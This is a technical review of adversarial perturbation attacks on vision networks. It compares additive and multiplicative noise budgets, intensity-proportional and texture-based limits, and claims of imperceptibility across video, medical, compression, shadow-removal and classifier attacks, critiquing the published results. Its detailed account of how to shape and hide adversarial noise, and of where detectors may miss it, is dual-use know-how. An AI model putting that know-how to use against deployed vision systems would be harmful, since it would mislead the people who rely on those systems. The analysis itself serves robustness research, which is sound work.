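Lo and Patel tested MultAV on a 3D ResNet-18 network using UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short videos showing 101 kinds of action. The network recognised the action in 76.9% of the videos without an attack, but in only 7.2% when attacked with r = 1.04 and five steps of α = 1.01.

Additive noise did slightly more damage. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) attacked the same kind of network on the same videos with a budget of 4/255 and five steps of 1/255, and accuracy fell to 2.6%.

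*MultAV* mainly studies how adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, transfers between additive and multiplicative noise. Lo and Patel trained one copy of the network on additive noise and another on multiplicative noise, and attacked both with MultAV. They repeated this with two variants of a defence that removes noise from the network's internal features. The table combines their results with the accuracy that Lo and colleagues measured for networks both trained on and attacked with additive noise.

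| Network | Trained on MultAV, attacked with MultAV | Trained on additive noise, attacked with MultAV | Trained on additive noise, attacked with additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | 47.0% | 41.6% | 33.9% |
| With 3D feature denoising | 42.7% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| With 2D feature denoising | 41.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% |

Training on additive noise gave 5 to 12 percentage points less protection against MultAV than training on MultAV did. Lo and Patel present this as a threat to existing defences. The threat looks smaller in the last column, where the additively trained networks did at least as well against MultAV as against the noise they had trained on.

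The comparison also depends on how the two budgets are matched. A factor of 1.04 and a change of four codes are equal only at code 100. The additive budget allows larger changes below that code, and the ratio bound allows larger changes above it. The relative strength of the attacks could therefore vary with the brightness of the footage, but neither paper reports separate results for dark and bright videos.

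Lo and Patel also made multiplicative versions of attacks that are meant to be visible. The largest gap between the two kinds of training, 15 points, came from an attack that changes only a ten-pixel border around each frame. For an attack on 100 scattered pixels per frame, the gap was under one point. They attribute this to isolated pixels looking much the same whether the attack adds or multiplies.

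### Invisibility asserted, and two doubts from medicine

Lo and Patel write that the ratio bound can keep the changes imperceptible, but they support this only with example frames and did not test it with viewers. Still frames also can't show flicker, which viewers might notice if the noise differs from one frame to the next.

Two groups working on medical images tried pixel-by-pixel multiplicative noise and disliked how it looked. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, wanted to imitate the bias field, the slow drift in brightness that uneven radiation causes across an X-ray. They multiplied the image by a field, took logarithms to turn the multiplication into an addition, and limited the size of the added term. When every pixel could vary separately, the attack fooled the network, but the field looked like noise.

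*Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for photographs of the retina. The attack multiplies each pixel by an exposure factor E and limits E − 1, and the paper describes the resulting noise as "easily perceived". Limiting E − 1 is nearly the same as a ratio bound when the limit is small, but the two differ when it is larger. A limit of 0.5 on E − 1 lets a pixel fall to half its value, while a ratio bound of 1.5 stops it at two thirds.

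These judgements don't show that MultAV's noise is visible, because the changes may have been much larger than MultAV's. Tian and colleagues used ten steps of 0.06 on the logarithm. If all ten went the same way and no limit applied, a pixel would change by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.04 in MultAV. Both groups also wanted a natural-looking lighting defect, which is a stricter aim than noise that nobody notices. But their experience shows that multiplying instead of adding isn't enough to hide noise.

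Both groups responded by making the multiplier vary smoothly across the image. Tian and colleagues described the field with a polynomial that they could bend locally. This made the X-rays look more realistic but weakened the attack. It fooled ResNet50 on 38.7% of the X-rays, while most of the additive attacks, with a budget of about 25 code values, reached 100%. The smooth fields transferred better to networks they were not computed on. Fields computed on ResNet50 fooled DenseNet121 14.1% of the time, while no additive attack computed on ResNet50 did so more than 0.2% of the time.

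### Defences and detectors built for additive noise

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) provides a second test of additive training against multiplicative noise. A novelty detector learns what one class of images looks like and flags anything else, such as a defective product on an assembly line. The detectors in this paper are autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is novel. The attacker tries to make the detector mistake familiar images for new ones, and vice versa.

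The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen new image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Under attack the score can fall well below 0.5, because the attacker reverses the ranking. The table shows detectors after adversarial training on additive noise. As in the video experiments, the two budgets in each pair are equal at code 100.

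| Dataset | Additive budget | Ratio bound | Score under additive attack | Score under multiplicative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25/255 | 1.25 | 0.357 | 0.444 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16/255 | 1.16 | 0.368 | 0.327 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8/255 | 1.08 | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| MVTec-AD (product defects) | 2/255 | 1.02 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| ShanghaiTech (surveillance video) | 8/255 | 1.08 | 0.168 | 0.100 |

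The additively trained detectors did worse against multiplicative noise on three of the five datasets, about the same on MVTec-AD, and better on MNIST. MNIST digits are on a black background, which a multiplicative attack can't change. Fashion-MNIST also has black backgrounds, and without any defence the multiplicative attack was weaker on both datasets. With adversarial training it became the stronger attack on Fashion-MNIST, so the background can't be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech scores are weaker evidence about the noise, because those detectors scored only about 0.55 and 0.53 even on clean images.

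Lo and colleagues also propose a defence that replaces most of the compressed representation with patterns learned from the familiar class. It was also trained only on additive noise, yet it had the best score of any defence against the multiplicative attack on every dataset, from 0.175 on ShanghaiTech to 0.725 on MNIST. A defence's design can therefore help it carry over to multiplicative noise even when it is trained only on additive noise.

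While novelty detectors look for unfamiliar content, other software looks for the adversarial noise itself. This raises the question of whether a program built to find additive noise would also find noise that scales with brightness. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a classifier and trained it to separate clean images from attacked ones. It also detected attacks similar to, or weaker than, the one it was trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a linear filter, like those that uncover hidden messages in images, to find additive noise in MNIST digits. The filter found the noise reliably for several attack settings.

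Both works are older than MultAV. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) presents a later defence, in which a module detects which type of attack a video has undergone and routes the video to a matching part of the network. All four attacks in that work are additive. No published work seems to have tested a detector built for additive noise on noise that follows a ratio bound.

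A ratio bound could make adversarial noise either harder or easier to detect. On MNIST, it leaves the black background untouched, so any filter that relies on traces there would find none. In photographs, however, brightness-scaled noise may stand out. Natural photon noise grows as the square root of the light, so after gamma encoding it spans roughly the same number of code values in dark and bright regions. Under a ratio bound, adversarial noise grows in proportion to the code value, so a program that compared the grain in shadows and highlights could find the mismatch. Camera processing and compression would reduce this difference, and only an experiment could show how much remains.

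### Multiplicative perturbations in training

Multiplicative perturbations can also be large. In *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, Yang and Ji (2019) multiply an image by a mask of zeros and ones, which keeps some pixels and turns the rest black. A network generates the mask to change the classifier's prediction as much as possible, with a penalty for blanking too many pixels. The classifier then learns to give consistent answers despite the missing parts.

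Such a mask would violate any finite ratio bound, because changing a positive value to zero gives an infinite ratio. Yang and Ji did not intend to hide the mask, and they consider it an advantage that people can see which regions it covers. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary images. On four classification benchmarks, their method matched or beat the best existing methods, and it trained about 30% faster than the additive equivalents.

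*Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) uses multiplication more gently, to train networks that outline organs in magnetic resonance scans. The attack sets the logarithm of the multiplier at a coarse grid of control points, interpolates a smooth surface between them, and takes the exponential to get the multiplier. The X-ray attack uses the same logarithmic step, and in both attacks the smoothness keeps the result looking like a real scanning defect.

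### T-MLA: a logarithm that favours dark pixels

Using a logarithm does not guarantee agreement with Weber's law either. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) attacks neural image compression, in which one network compresses an image into a small file and another rebuilds it. The attack aims to badly degrade the rebuilt image while leaving the input image looking unchanged.

The attack first applies a wavelet transform, which splits the image into a coarse version and several layers of detail. The detail coefficients record differences between neighbouring areas, so they are close to zero in a smooth region and large at a strong edge. T-MLA changes each coefficient w using a noise value n:

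w′ = sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n).

Taking exp(|w|) out of the logarithm gives

|w′| = |w| + log(1 + n · exp(−|w|)) ≈ |w| + n · exp(−|w|)

when n is small. The effective noise therefore shrinks exponentially as the coefficient grows. MultAV's rule does the opposite because it takes the same operations in the reverse order. Multiplying a pixel by a factor amounts to taking its logarithm, adding a number and then taking the exponential, and the resulting change grows with the pixel.

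Kalmykov and colleagues also test a version without wavelets, which applies the formula directly to pixel values between 0 and 1. If n equals eight code values, a pixel at 20 changes by 7.3 code values, one at 128 by 4.8 and one at 230 by 3.2. Under MultAV's bound of 1.04, the same pixels can rise by 0.8, 5.1 and 9.2. Only pure black behaves the same under both rules, staying at zero because the sign of zero is zero.

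The full attack has the same tendency in its coarse layer. Each coefficient w in that layer is eight times the average brightness of an 8-by-8 block, so the factor exp(−|w|) is about 0.53 for a block at code 20 and 0.0007 for one at code 230. The darker block therefore receives about 700 times as much of this noise, but with the published settings it still shifts by only about 0.3 codes.

In the detail layers, the formula depends on local contrast instead of brightness. Kalmykov and colleagues argue that large coefficients belong to edges and contours, where a change would damage important structure, and that noise can be hidden in the small ones. Legge's measurements of contrast masking imply instead that noise would be harder to see in the large coefficients.

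The noise is nevertheless very faint. On one of the three compression networks, the images attacked with T-MLA had an average PSNR of 55.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.4 code values. A stronger additive method, which Kalmykov and colleagues tuned to the same network, did about as much damage but made a typical change of 2 code values, five times as large. The rebuilt image was at 25.2 decibels with that method and 25.0 with T-MLA. The standard additive attack is a less fair comparison because it did far more damage, lowering the rebuilt image to 8.9 decibels. Its attacked images had a PSNR of 40.2 decibels, or a typical change of 2.5 code values.

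Such small changes may not survive in an ordinary image file. Rounding to whole code values alone introduces a typical error of 0.3 code values, and the published algorithm has no rounding step. Kalmykov and colleagues judge invisibility by image-quality metrics, including a mean LPIPS of 0.003 for T-MLA and 0.545 for the standard additive attack. The 0.545 is surprisingly high for noise of 2.5 code values, since Eddoubi and colleagues measured only 0.40 for noise at 32/255. The low score for T-MLA is plausible for changes of less than one code value. But it reflects how little noise there is, and isn't evidence that the log-exponential formula puts the noise in the right places.

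## Redistributing the budget by brightness: attacks on shadow removal

Shadow removal means restoring the part of a photograph that lies in shadow, so that the whole scene looks evenly lit. Shadows hamper software that detects or tracks objects, and most recent methods use neural networks to remove them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning*, write a shadowed image as

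I_s = A · I_f,

where I_f is the same scene without the shadow and A is a factor that varies from place to place. It is 1 in the lit area and less than 1 in the shadow.

In a photograph with a shadow, an additive budget allows the same absolute change in the dark and bright regions, which is a much larger relative change in the dark one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-Adaptive Attacks*, therefore make the limit proportional to each pixel's intensity. MultAV's ratio bound has nearly the same effect on a single pixel, but Wang and colleagues also match the total budget to that of a uniform attack, so whatever they take from the shadow is added to the lit region.

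### A limit proportional to intensity

The attacker wants to spoil the restored image. Starting from random noise, the attack takes 20 sign-based steps that push the network's output away from its output on the clean photograph, as measured by l-2 distance. After each step it clips the noise to the limit, which in the uniform version is |δᵢ| ≤ ε_u for every pixel value i. The shadow-adaptive version limits the normalised perturbation, which is the noise divided by the intensity Iᵢ:

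|δᵢ / Iᵢ| ≤ ε_a, or equivalently |δᵢ| ≤ ε_a · Iᵢ.

Wang and colleagues set ε_a to 8/255, which here means 3.1% of the pixel's own value, not eight code values as in most papers. White may therefore change by eight code values, middle grey by four and black not at all.

To compare the two attacks, they match the l-1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. If every one of the n values in the image uses its full limit, the adaptive attack's total is

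ε_a · (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) = n · ε_a · Ī,

where Ī is the average intensity of the image. The uniform attack's total is n · ε_u, so the two are equal when ε_u = ε_a · Ī. The uniform budget thus differs from image to image, and is smaller for dark photographs.

### An image half in shadow

If half the pixels in a grey image are at code 30 and half at 180, the average is 105, so with ε_a = 8/255 the matching uniform budget is 3.29 code values. The adaptive attack allows 0.94 in the shadow and 5.65 in the lit half, which also averages 3.29. Compared with the uniform attack, the limit is 71% lower in the shadow and 71% higher in the lit half. In general, each pixel's adaptive limit is the uniform limit multiplied by Iᵢ / Ī.

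The table shows how the largest upward step changes the light from an sRGB screen and how large that step is on the CIE lightness scale.

| Measure | Uniform, shadow | Uniform, lit | Adaptive, shadow | Adaptive, lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in code values | 3.29 | 3.29 | 0.94 | 5.65 |
| Luminance change, no stray light | 19% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Luminance change, stray light 5% of white | 3.9% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
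| CIE lightness units | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

As with MultAV's ratio bound, the result depends on the room's lighting and the scale. In a dark room and under Weber's law, the adaptive attack is better hidden, because the largest relative change falls from 19% to 7%. With ordinary room light, the largest relative change rises from 3.9% to 6.4%, and on the lightness scale the largest step rises from 1.6 to 2.1 units. A viewer who spots the noise where it is most visible might therefore notice the adaptive version sooner, in the lit half.

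The trade-off improves when the shadow is smaller. If only a tenth of the image has a brightness of 30 and the rest has 180, the average is 165 and the uniform budget is 5.18. The adaptive attack again lowers the limit in the shadow to 0.94, but raises it in the lit region by only 9%, to 5.65.

Equal l-1 totals also leave the other norms unequal. In the half-and-half image, the adaptive noise at its limits has an l-2 norm 23% larger than the uniform noise and an l-infinity norm 71% larger. Its l-2 norm cannot be smaller, because for a fixed average the sum of squares is lowest when all the changes are equal. Matching the l-2 norm instead would cut the adaptive limits to 0.77 and 4.60 codes. Matching the l-1 norm therefore gives the adaptive attack a larger budget under the other two norms.

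Saving the result as an 8-bit file would break even the l-1 match. An attacker who stayed strictly within the limits could change the lit pixels by five codes and the shadow pixels by none, an average of 2.5, while the uniform attack could change every pixel by three. Wang and colleagues do not discuss rounding.

### Damage to the restored photographs

Wang and colleagues used two versions of one dataset, ISTD and ISTD+. ISTD has 1,330 training scenes and 540 test scenes, mostly outdoors and with sharp-edged shadows. Each scene has a photograph with the shadow, another taken after removing the object that cast it, and a mask that marks the shadow's outline. The light sometimes changed between the two photographs, and ISTD+ corrects for this.

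The comparison of the uniform and adaptive attacks used one network, ShadowFormer, which uses the lit part of the picture to restore the part in shadow. The scores measure how closely the restored image matches the true shadow-free photograph, so a lower score means a more damaging attack.

| Dataset and ε_a | PSNR, uniform | PSNR, adaptive | SSIM, uniform | SSIM, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
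| ISTD, 8/255 | 19.40 | 19.68 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| ISTD, 16/255 | 16.44 | 16.62 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| ISTD+, 8/255 | 26.44 | 27.28 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| ISTD+, 16/255 | 22.74 | 23.65 | 0.885 | 0.879 |

Without an attack, ShadowFormer scores 30.58 decibels on ISTD and 32.73 on ISTD+. On ISTD, the weaker adaptive attack raises the typical error in the output from about 7.5 code values to 26, far more than the noise that causes it. The damage on ISTD+ is smaller but still serious. Guo, Wang and colleagues report 20.46 decibels for ISTD+ photographs with their shadows intact, so under the stronger attacks the network does only slightly better than leaving the shadow in place. The comparison is approximate because ShadowFormer scores almost 3 decibels higher in their survey than in the attack paper.

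The adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the uniform one by PSNR in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.9 decibels. SSIM was almost the same for both. Wang and colleagues reasonably call the two attacks comparable in strength, but redistributing the budget by brightness did not make the attack stronger.

The adaptive attack trailed the uniform one by less than 1 decibel in the measurements, much less than if the network had only brightened the shadow. To undo a shadow that darkens code 180 to 30, a network has to multiply by six, and a network that did only this would also multiply the noise there by six. In the half-and-half image, 3.29 codes of uniform noise in the shadow would become about 20 in the output, while the adaptive attack's 0.94 would become 5.65, the same as in the lit half. The adaptive attack would then trail by about 8 decibels. Since the measured gap is so much smaller,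 most of the damage must come from something other than this amplification.

Wang and colleagues then ran the adaptive attack on ShadowFormer, BMNet, Unfold-Shadow, SG-ShadowNet and DC-ShadowNet at five budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, and scored the shadow and lit regions separately. All the networks except DC-ShadowNet were trained on matched pairs of photographs. At the largest budget on ISTD, all five networks lost around 10 decibels or more.

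On ISTD, the four networks trained on pairs were more robust in the shadow than in the lit region, where the attacked outputs have visible artefacts. On ISTD+, their outputs were more distorted in the shadow. DC-ShadowNet was more robust in the shadow on both datasets. The attack adds so little noise to the shadow that better results there are expected. The ISTD+ result is therefore more informative, because the four networks did worst where the input had changed least. Noise in the lit region may have contributed, at least in networks that use the lit region to restore the shadow. Regional scores for the uniform attack would help separate these effects, but Wang and colleagues give none.

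### Visibility judged from pictures

The argument for the adaptive attack depends on its noise being harder to see, and Wang and colleagues call that noise "significantly more imperceptible". They support this with example photographs, enlarged details with the noise tripled, and maps of the normalised perturbation δ/I. They report no test with viewers and no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS score for the attacked input, although they score the restored output throughout.

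The maps of δ/I, the noise relative to the original intensity, look even across the image from the adaptive attack and bright in the shadow of the image from the uniform attack. The adaptive attack limits δ/I directly, so its map would look even whether or not people could see the noise. Wang and colleagues link the map to vision by citing Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* for the claim that people are more sensitive to a disturbance relative to the original intensity. However, the intensity here, as in MultAV, is a gamma-encoded pixel value, not luminance.

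Scoring the attacked input takes little extra work. *RefSR-Adv* (2026), which attacks networks that sharpen an image using a reference picture, lists PSNR and SSIM for the attacked input under the heading "stealthiness". With a uniform budget of 8/255 and 50 steps, PSNR was 35.7 decibels for one network and 37.0 for another. Those scores correspond to typical changes of about 4 code values, half the budget.

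Such scores would still need checking against viewers' judgments. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, computed noise that raises VMAF, a video-quality metric, and found that the size of the noise can grow roughly in proportion to the image's brightness. Changes of about 10 code values in a limited area raised the score by around 60%, while the picture looked almost the same.

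### What an equal total proves

Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns the largest total that each attack could reach. The totals that shadow-removal attacks actually reach are unknown and may be lower, given that *RefSR-Adv* left half of its budget unused. Attacks on classifiers tend to use more of their budget. *GreedyPixel* (2025) examined 1,000 successful attacks with a uniform budget of 4/255 and found that 70% of the changes were at the limit.

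Two attacks with exactly the same total budget can still differ in strength. For small changes, noise on a pixel value adds roughly |gᵢ| · bᵢ to the attacker's objective, where bᵢ is the limit for that value and gᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose a network is twice as sensitive in the shadow as in the lit half of the example image. The uniform attack then gains an average of 4.94 units per value and the adaptive attack 3.76, about 24% less. If the network is instead twice as sensitive in the lit half, the adaptive attack gains 24% more than the uniform one. An equal-budget comparison of damage therefore mainly measures whether the model is more sensitive in bright or dark areas. ShadowFormer's results suggest that it was about equally sensitive in both on ISTD and somewhat more sensitive in dark areas on ISTD+.

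An equal l-1 total does not mean equal visibility either. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues had people increase the noise in a photograph step by step until they could just see a difference from the original. They kept the answers of 42 participants who passed attention checks. On a picture of a panda, just-noticeable noise from the fast gradient sign method had a median l-1 total of 1,068,581. For 96 scattered pixels that changed in all three colour channels, the median was 8,928, about 120 times smaller. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the altered images that looked closest to an original, and their ranking also differed from the ranking by l-1 norm.

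Sen and colleagues also tested other norms, but none fitted the answers well. The l-3 norm, which gives large changes more weight than the l-1 or l-2 norm, came closest. The adaptive noise in the half-and-half image is 36% larger than the uniform noise by that norm. This is weak evidence against the adaptive attack, because these norms don't account for pixel brightness.

The panda result also gives a rough scale for comparison, since the total for the sign-based noise averages about 4 code values across the picture's 268,203 values. The uniform attack in the half-and-half example averages 3.29 at the smaller budget and 6.59 at the larger one, so its noise may be close to the threshold in the first case and above it in the second.

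### Spending the budget where the model is sensitive

In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) also redistribute a fixed l-1 budget, but to make the attack stronger. They attack image classifiers with noise that may average at most 4/255 over the image. Each location also has its own cap, drawn at random around 12/255, so the attack can't put all the noise on a few pixels.

Before the attack starts, they compute how strongly the model's score for the correct class depends on each location. They scale this importance map M to an average of 1 and add a reward to the attack's objective that is proportional to

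(M₁ − 1)·|δ₁| + (M₂ − 1)·|δ₂| + … .

The attack is rewarded for adding noise where importance is above average and penalized where it is below. Without subtracting 1, the attack would be rewarded for noise anywhere, and in the reported tests it then did worse than with no map. The map leaves the per-pixel caps and the total unchanged, whereas the shadow-adaptive attack changes the caps.

Shirian and Vadaei tested the attack on ten combinations of model and dataset, using models trained to resist attacks. In every case it succeeded more often than the best of three standard attacks under the same limits, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. The share of the noise in the most important tenth of the image rose from about 11% to between 19% and 30%. However, a method designed for l-1 budgets beat it under the same limits in all three cases where they compared the two.

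In a control experiment on one ImageNet model, the attack succeeded on 24.0% of images without a map, 29.2% with the map's values shuffled among locations, and 36.8% with the real map. Part of the gain therefore came from distributing the budget unevenly, regardless of where the model was sensitive.

The stronger attack also changed the images more, according to the metrics. The table gives averages over the four ImageNet models and includes the strongest standard attack for comparison. DISTS is another learned measure of image difference, with lower scores for more similar images.

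| Measure | Standard attack | Importance-guided attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 31.6% | 44.5% |
| Average change, in code values | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Largest change, in code values | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| LPIPS | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| DISTS | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| SSIM | 0.950 | 0.937 |

Shirian and Vadaei conclude that the higher success rate is "not a free improvement in visual similarity". They did not test this with human viewers either, but their LPIPS result deserves some weight because *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared seven kinds of attack in a study with human observers and found that LPIPS agreed well with how easily people noticed the changes.

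The scrambled map would be a useful control for the shadow-adaptive attack too. Shuffling the attack's limits among the pixels would keep the maximum l-1, l-2 and l-infinity norms the same and remove only the link to brightness. If viewers noticed the shuffled noise more often, it would mean that the placement by brightness hides the original noise. To decide whether the adaptive attack is worth using, a researcher could raise ε_a until the attack did as much damage as the uniform one, and then ask viewers which noise they notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* makes a similar comparison for classifiers by plotting each attack's success rate against the share of viewers' answers that were correct.

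## Combining intensity with local variation: sparse attacks and invisible patches

The ratio bound and the shadow-adaptive limit depend only on a pixel's own value, so they allow as much noise on a smooth white wall as on white gravel. But contrast masking hides noise much better in the gravel. Some attacks therefore measure how much the image varies around each pixel and put more noise where it varies most. Two of them also scale the noise with the pixel's intensity, which raises the question of whether texture or intensity does more to hide it.

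### Perturbation sensitivity

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, use texture alone. (They are not the group that estimated the limits of visibility in 2015.) They take the standard deviation of the pixel values in a small square around each pixel xᵢ. For a square of three by three pixels it is

SD(xᵢ) = √( Σ (xₖ − μ)² / 9 ),

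where the sum runs over the nine pixels and μ is their average. The perturbation sensitivity is the inverse, Sen(xᵢ) = 1 / SD(xᵢ). The distance between the original and the attacked image is the sum of all the changes, each weighted by its sensitivity:

D = Σ |δᵢ| · Sen(xᵢ).

Changing a pixel by ten code values adds 0.6 to the distance where the standard deviation is 16 code values, and 12.5 where it is 0.8.

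The attacker picks a wrong class in advance and tries to widen the gap between the network's probability for that class and its highest probability for any other. The attack ranks the pixels by

priority = ∇Gap / Sen(xᵢ) = ∇Gap · SD(xᵢ),

where ∇Gap is how fast the gap grows as the pixel changes. Each round shifts the 20 highest-ranked pixels by about 2.5 code values and then computes the ranking again. The method is greedy: it takes the best individual pixels without comparing combinations, because there are some 17 trillion ways to choose even 10 pixels out of 100. It stops when the distance reaches a preset maximum.

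Brightness does not appear in these formulas, so adding 100 code values to every pixel in a neighbourhood leaves the sensitivity unchanged. A shadow, however, scales pixel values. If it cuts every code value to a third, the standard deviation also falls to a third and the sensitivity triples. For a single surface under changing light, perturbation sensitivity therefore acts much like a limit proportional to brightness. The two differ when a bright surface is smooth or a dark one is rough.

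Luo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph in which they changed ten pixels by the same amount, once on a cluttered desk and once on a black bag. The changes are hard to find on the desk and easy to see on the bag. They attribute this to the bag's smooth surface, but the bag is also dark, and the same change in pixel value makes a larger relative change in light there. The example therefore doesn't separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of darkness.

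The other evidence is weaker. The attack's average distance was 45 on MNIST and 52 on CIFAR-10, compared with 80 and 92 for an attack that pushes a few pixels to their extreme values. This is to be expected, since the attack was built to keep that distance small, and Luo and colleagues checked the ranking only by looking at example images themselves. In MNIST, the black background of a digit also has a standard deviation of zero and hence an infinite sensitivity, so an attack that changed it would have an infinite distance. The published averages must therefore depend on some minimum value that the paper does not give.

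Luo and colleagues also compared how well different attacks survive image processing at the same distance of 70. After JPEG compression, 76% of their attacked images still fooled the network, against 52% for the fast gradient sign method. Part of this advantage may come from adding more raw noise, because the distance gives less weight to changes in textured areas, and an attack that favours those areas can add more noise before it reaches 70.

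### The sigma-map

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, also make the limit depend on intensity. Their attacks are sparse, meaning they change as few pixels as possible. Without a limit on the size of the change, the few altered pixels take on colours such as pure red or black and stand out. A fixed limit would have to be tiny to hide a change in clear sky. Croce and Hein therefore derive each pixel's limit from the image to avoid changes along horizontal and vertical edges, where people spot them easily, and to keep the pixel's colour roughly the same.

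For each colour channel j of pixel i, they compute one standard deviation over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and another over the pixel and the neighbours above and below. With values between 0 and 1, the sigma-map is

σᵢⱼ = √ min(σᵢⱼ⁽ˣ⁾, σᵢⱼ⁽ʸ⁾).

Taking the minimum protects horizontal and vertical edges. A pixel on the upright of a door frame may differ sharply from its left neighbour, but it matches the pixels above and below, so σ is zero and the attack can't change it. Luo and colleagues' three-by-three square would give the same pixel a high standard deviation and direct more noise to it. The sigma-map doesn't protect diagonal edges, where the image varies in both directions. The square root raises small values relative to large ones, which gives the attack more room in mildly textured areas.

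A changed pixel takes the values

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ,

where κ sets the overall strength. Subtracting xᵢⱼ from both sides gives the limit on the change:

|yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| = |λᵢ| · σᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ ≤ κ · σᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ.

This is a limit proportional to intensity, as in the shadow-removal attack, except that the proportion κσᵢⱼ varies with the texture.

Croce and Hein multiply by the pixel value to preserve colour, and they do not mention Weber's law. All three channels of a pixel share the same λ. If the channels also have equal σ values, they change by the same factor, which keeps hue and saturation constant. Brightening a grass-green pixel by 10%, for example, changes its codes from 90, 120 and 50 to 99, 132 and 55. Adding 12 to each channel would instead give 102, 132 and 62, a paler green. When the σ values differ between channels, the colour shifts a little. Greyscale images have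 no colour to preserve, so Croce and Hein drop the intensity factor and use y = x + λσ.

### A wall and a patch of grass

Suppose a grass pixel, treated as grey for simplicity, has the code value 120, with 80 and 160 to its left and right and 100 and 140 above and below. The standard deviation is 32.7 code values along the row and 16.3 along the column. The smaller one is 0.064 on the scale from 0 to 1, and its square root is 0.253. With κ = 0.4, which Croce and Hein use for CIFAR-10, the pixel may change by 0.4 × 0.253 × 120, or 12.1 code values.

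A pixel on a perfectly flat wall can't change. But photographs of walls usually contain slight camera noise, and the table includes a wall pixel at 180 whose neighbours are at 179 and 181 in both directions. The last row shows the grass in a deep shadow that cuts every code value to a third. The final column shows how much more light an sRGB screen emits, without stray light, when the pixel rises by its full limit.

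| Pixel | Code value | Smaller standard deviation, in codes | σ | Limit, in codes | Luminance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wall | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wall with slight noise | 180 | 0.8 | 0.057 | 4.1 | +5% |
| Grass in sunlight | 120 | 16.3 | 0.253 | 12.1 | +23% |
| Grass in shadow | 40 | 5.4 | 0.146 | 2.3 | +11% |

The sunlit grass varies 20 times as much as the noisy wall, but its limit is only three times as high, because the square root reduces the factor to 4.5 and the grass's lower intensity reduces it further. Camera noise of only one code value allows a change of four on a wall that looks smooth. For a large patch, a 5% change in light would be about twice the Weber fraction of the cones.

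In the shadow, the limit for the grass falls by a factor of 5.2, which is the intensity factor's drop of 3 times the texture factor's drop of 1.7. For a given surface, the sigma-map's limit thus falls as the 1.5 power of the code value, faster than a proportional limit would. By Weber's law, it is stricter in shadows than it needs to be.

### Success rates and numbers of pixels

The limit makes the attack much weaker. Without it, Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack succeeded on 99.6% of the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and half of the successful attacks changed no more than two of the 1,024 pixels. It succeeded on 97.4% of MNIST images with a median of 7 pixels out of 784, and on 93.3% of ImageNet images with a median of 50 out of 50,176.

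For the sigma-map, Croce and Hein report how accurate a second pair of classifiers remained under attack. The approximate success rates in the table are based on the ratio of this accuracy to the accuracy on clean images. The gradient attack adapts the usual repeated-step method to change only the pixels that matter most.

| Attack | Pixels it may change (MNIST / CIFAR-10) | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR-10 |
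|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch, no limit per pixel | 15 / 10 | 91% | 98% |
| Gradient attack, no limit per pixel | 15 / 10 | 96% | 92% |
| CornerSearch with sigma-map | 50 / 100 | 19% | 41% |
| Gradient attack with sigma-map | 50 / 100 | 50% | 69% |

Even with ten times as many pixels on CIFAR-10, the sigma-map attacks succeeded far less often. Adversarial training weakened them further. It cut the gradient attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 69% to about 37% when it used ordinary additive noise with an l-infinity limit, and to about 18% when it used sigma-map noise.

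In one published CIFAR-10 example from Croce and Hein, the unlimited attack changed 0.2% of the pixels, an attack with a fixed limit changed 1.2%, and the sigma-map attack changed 7.9%, or about 81 pixels. They describe the sigma-map changes as imperceivable and the others as visible. But the fixed limit was 25 code values, twice what the sigma-map allows in the sunlit grass, so the fixed-limit attack's noise may have been more visible simply because it was larger.

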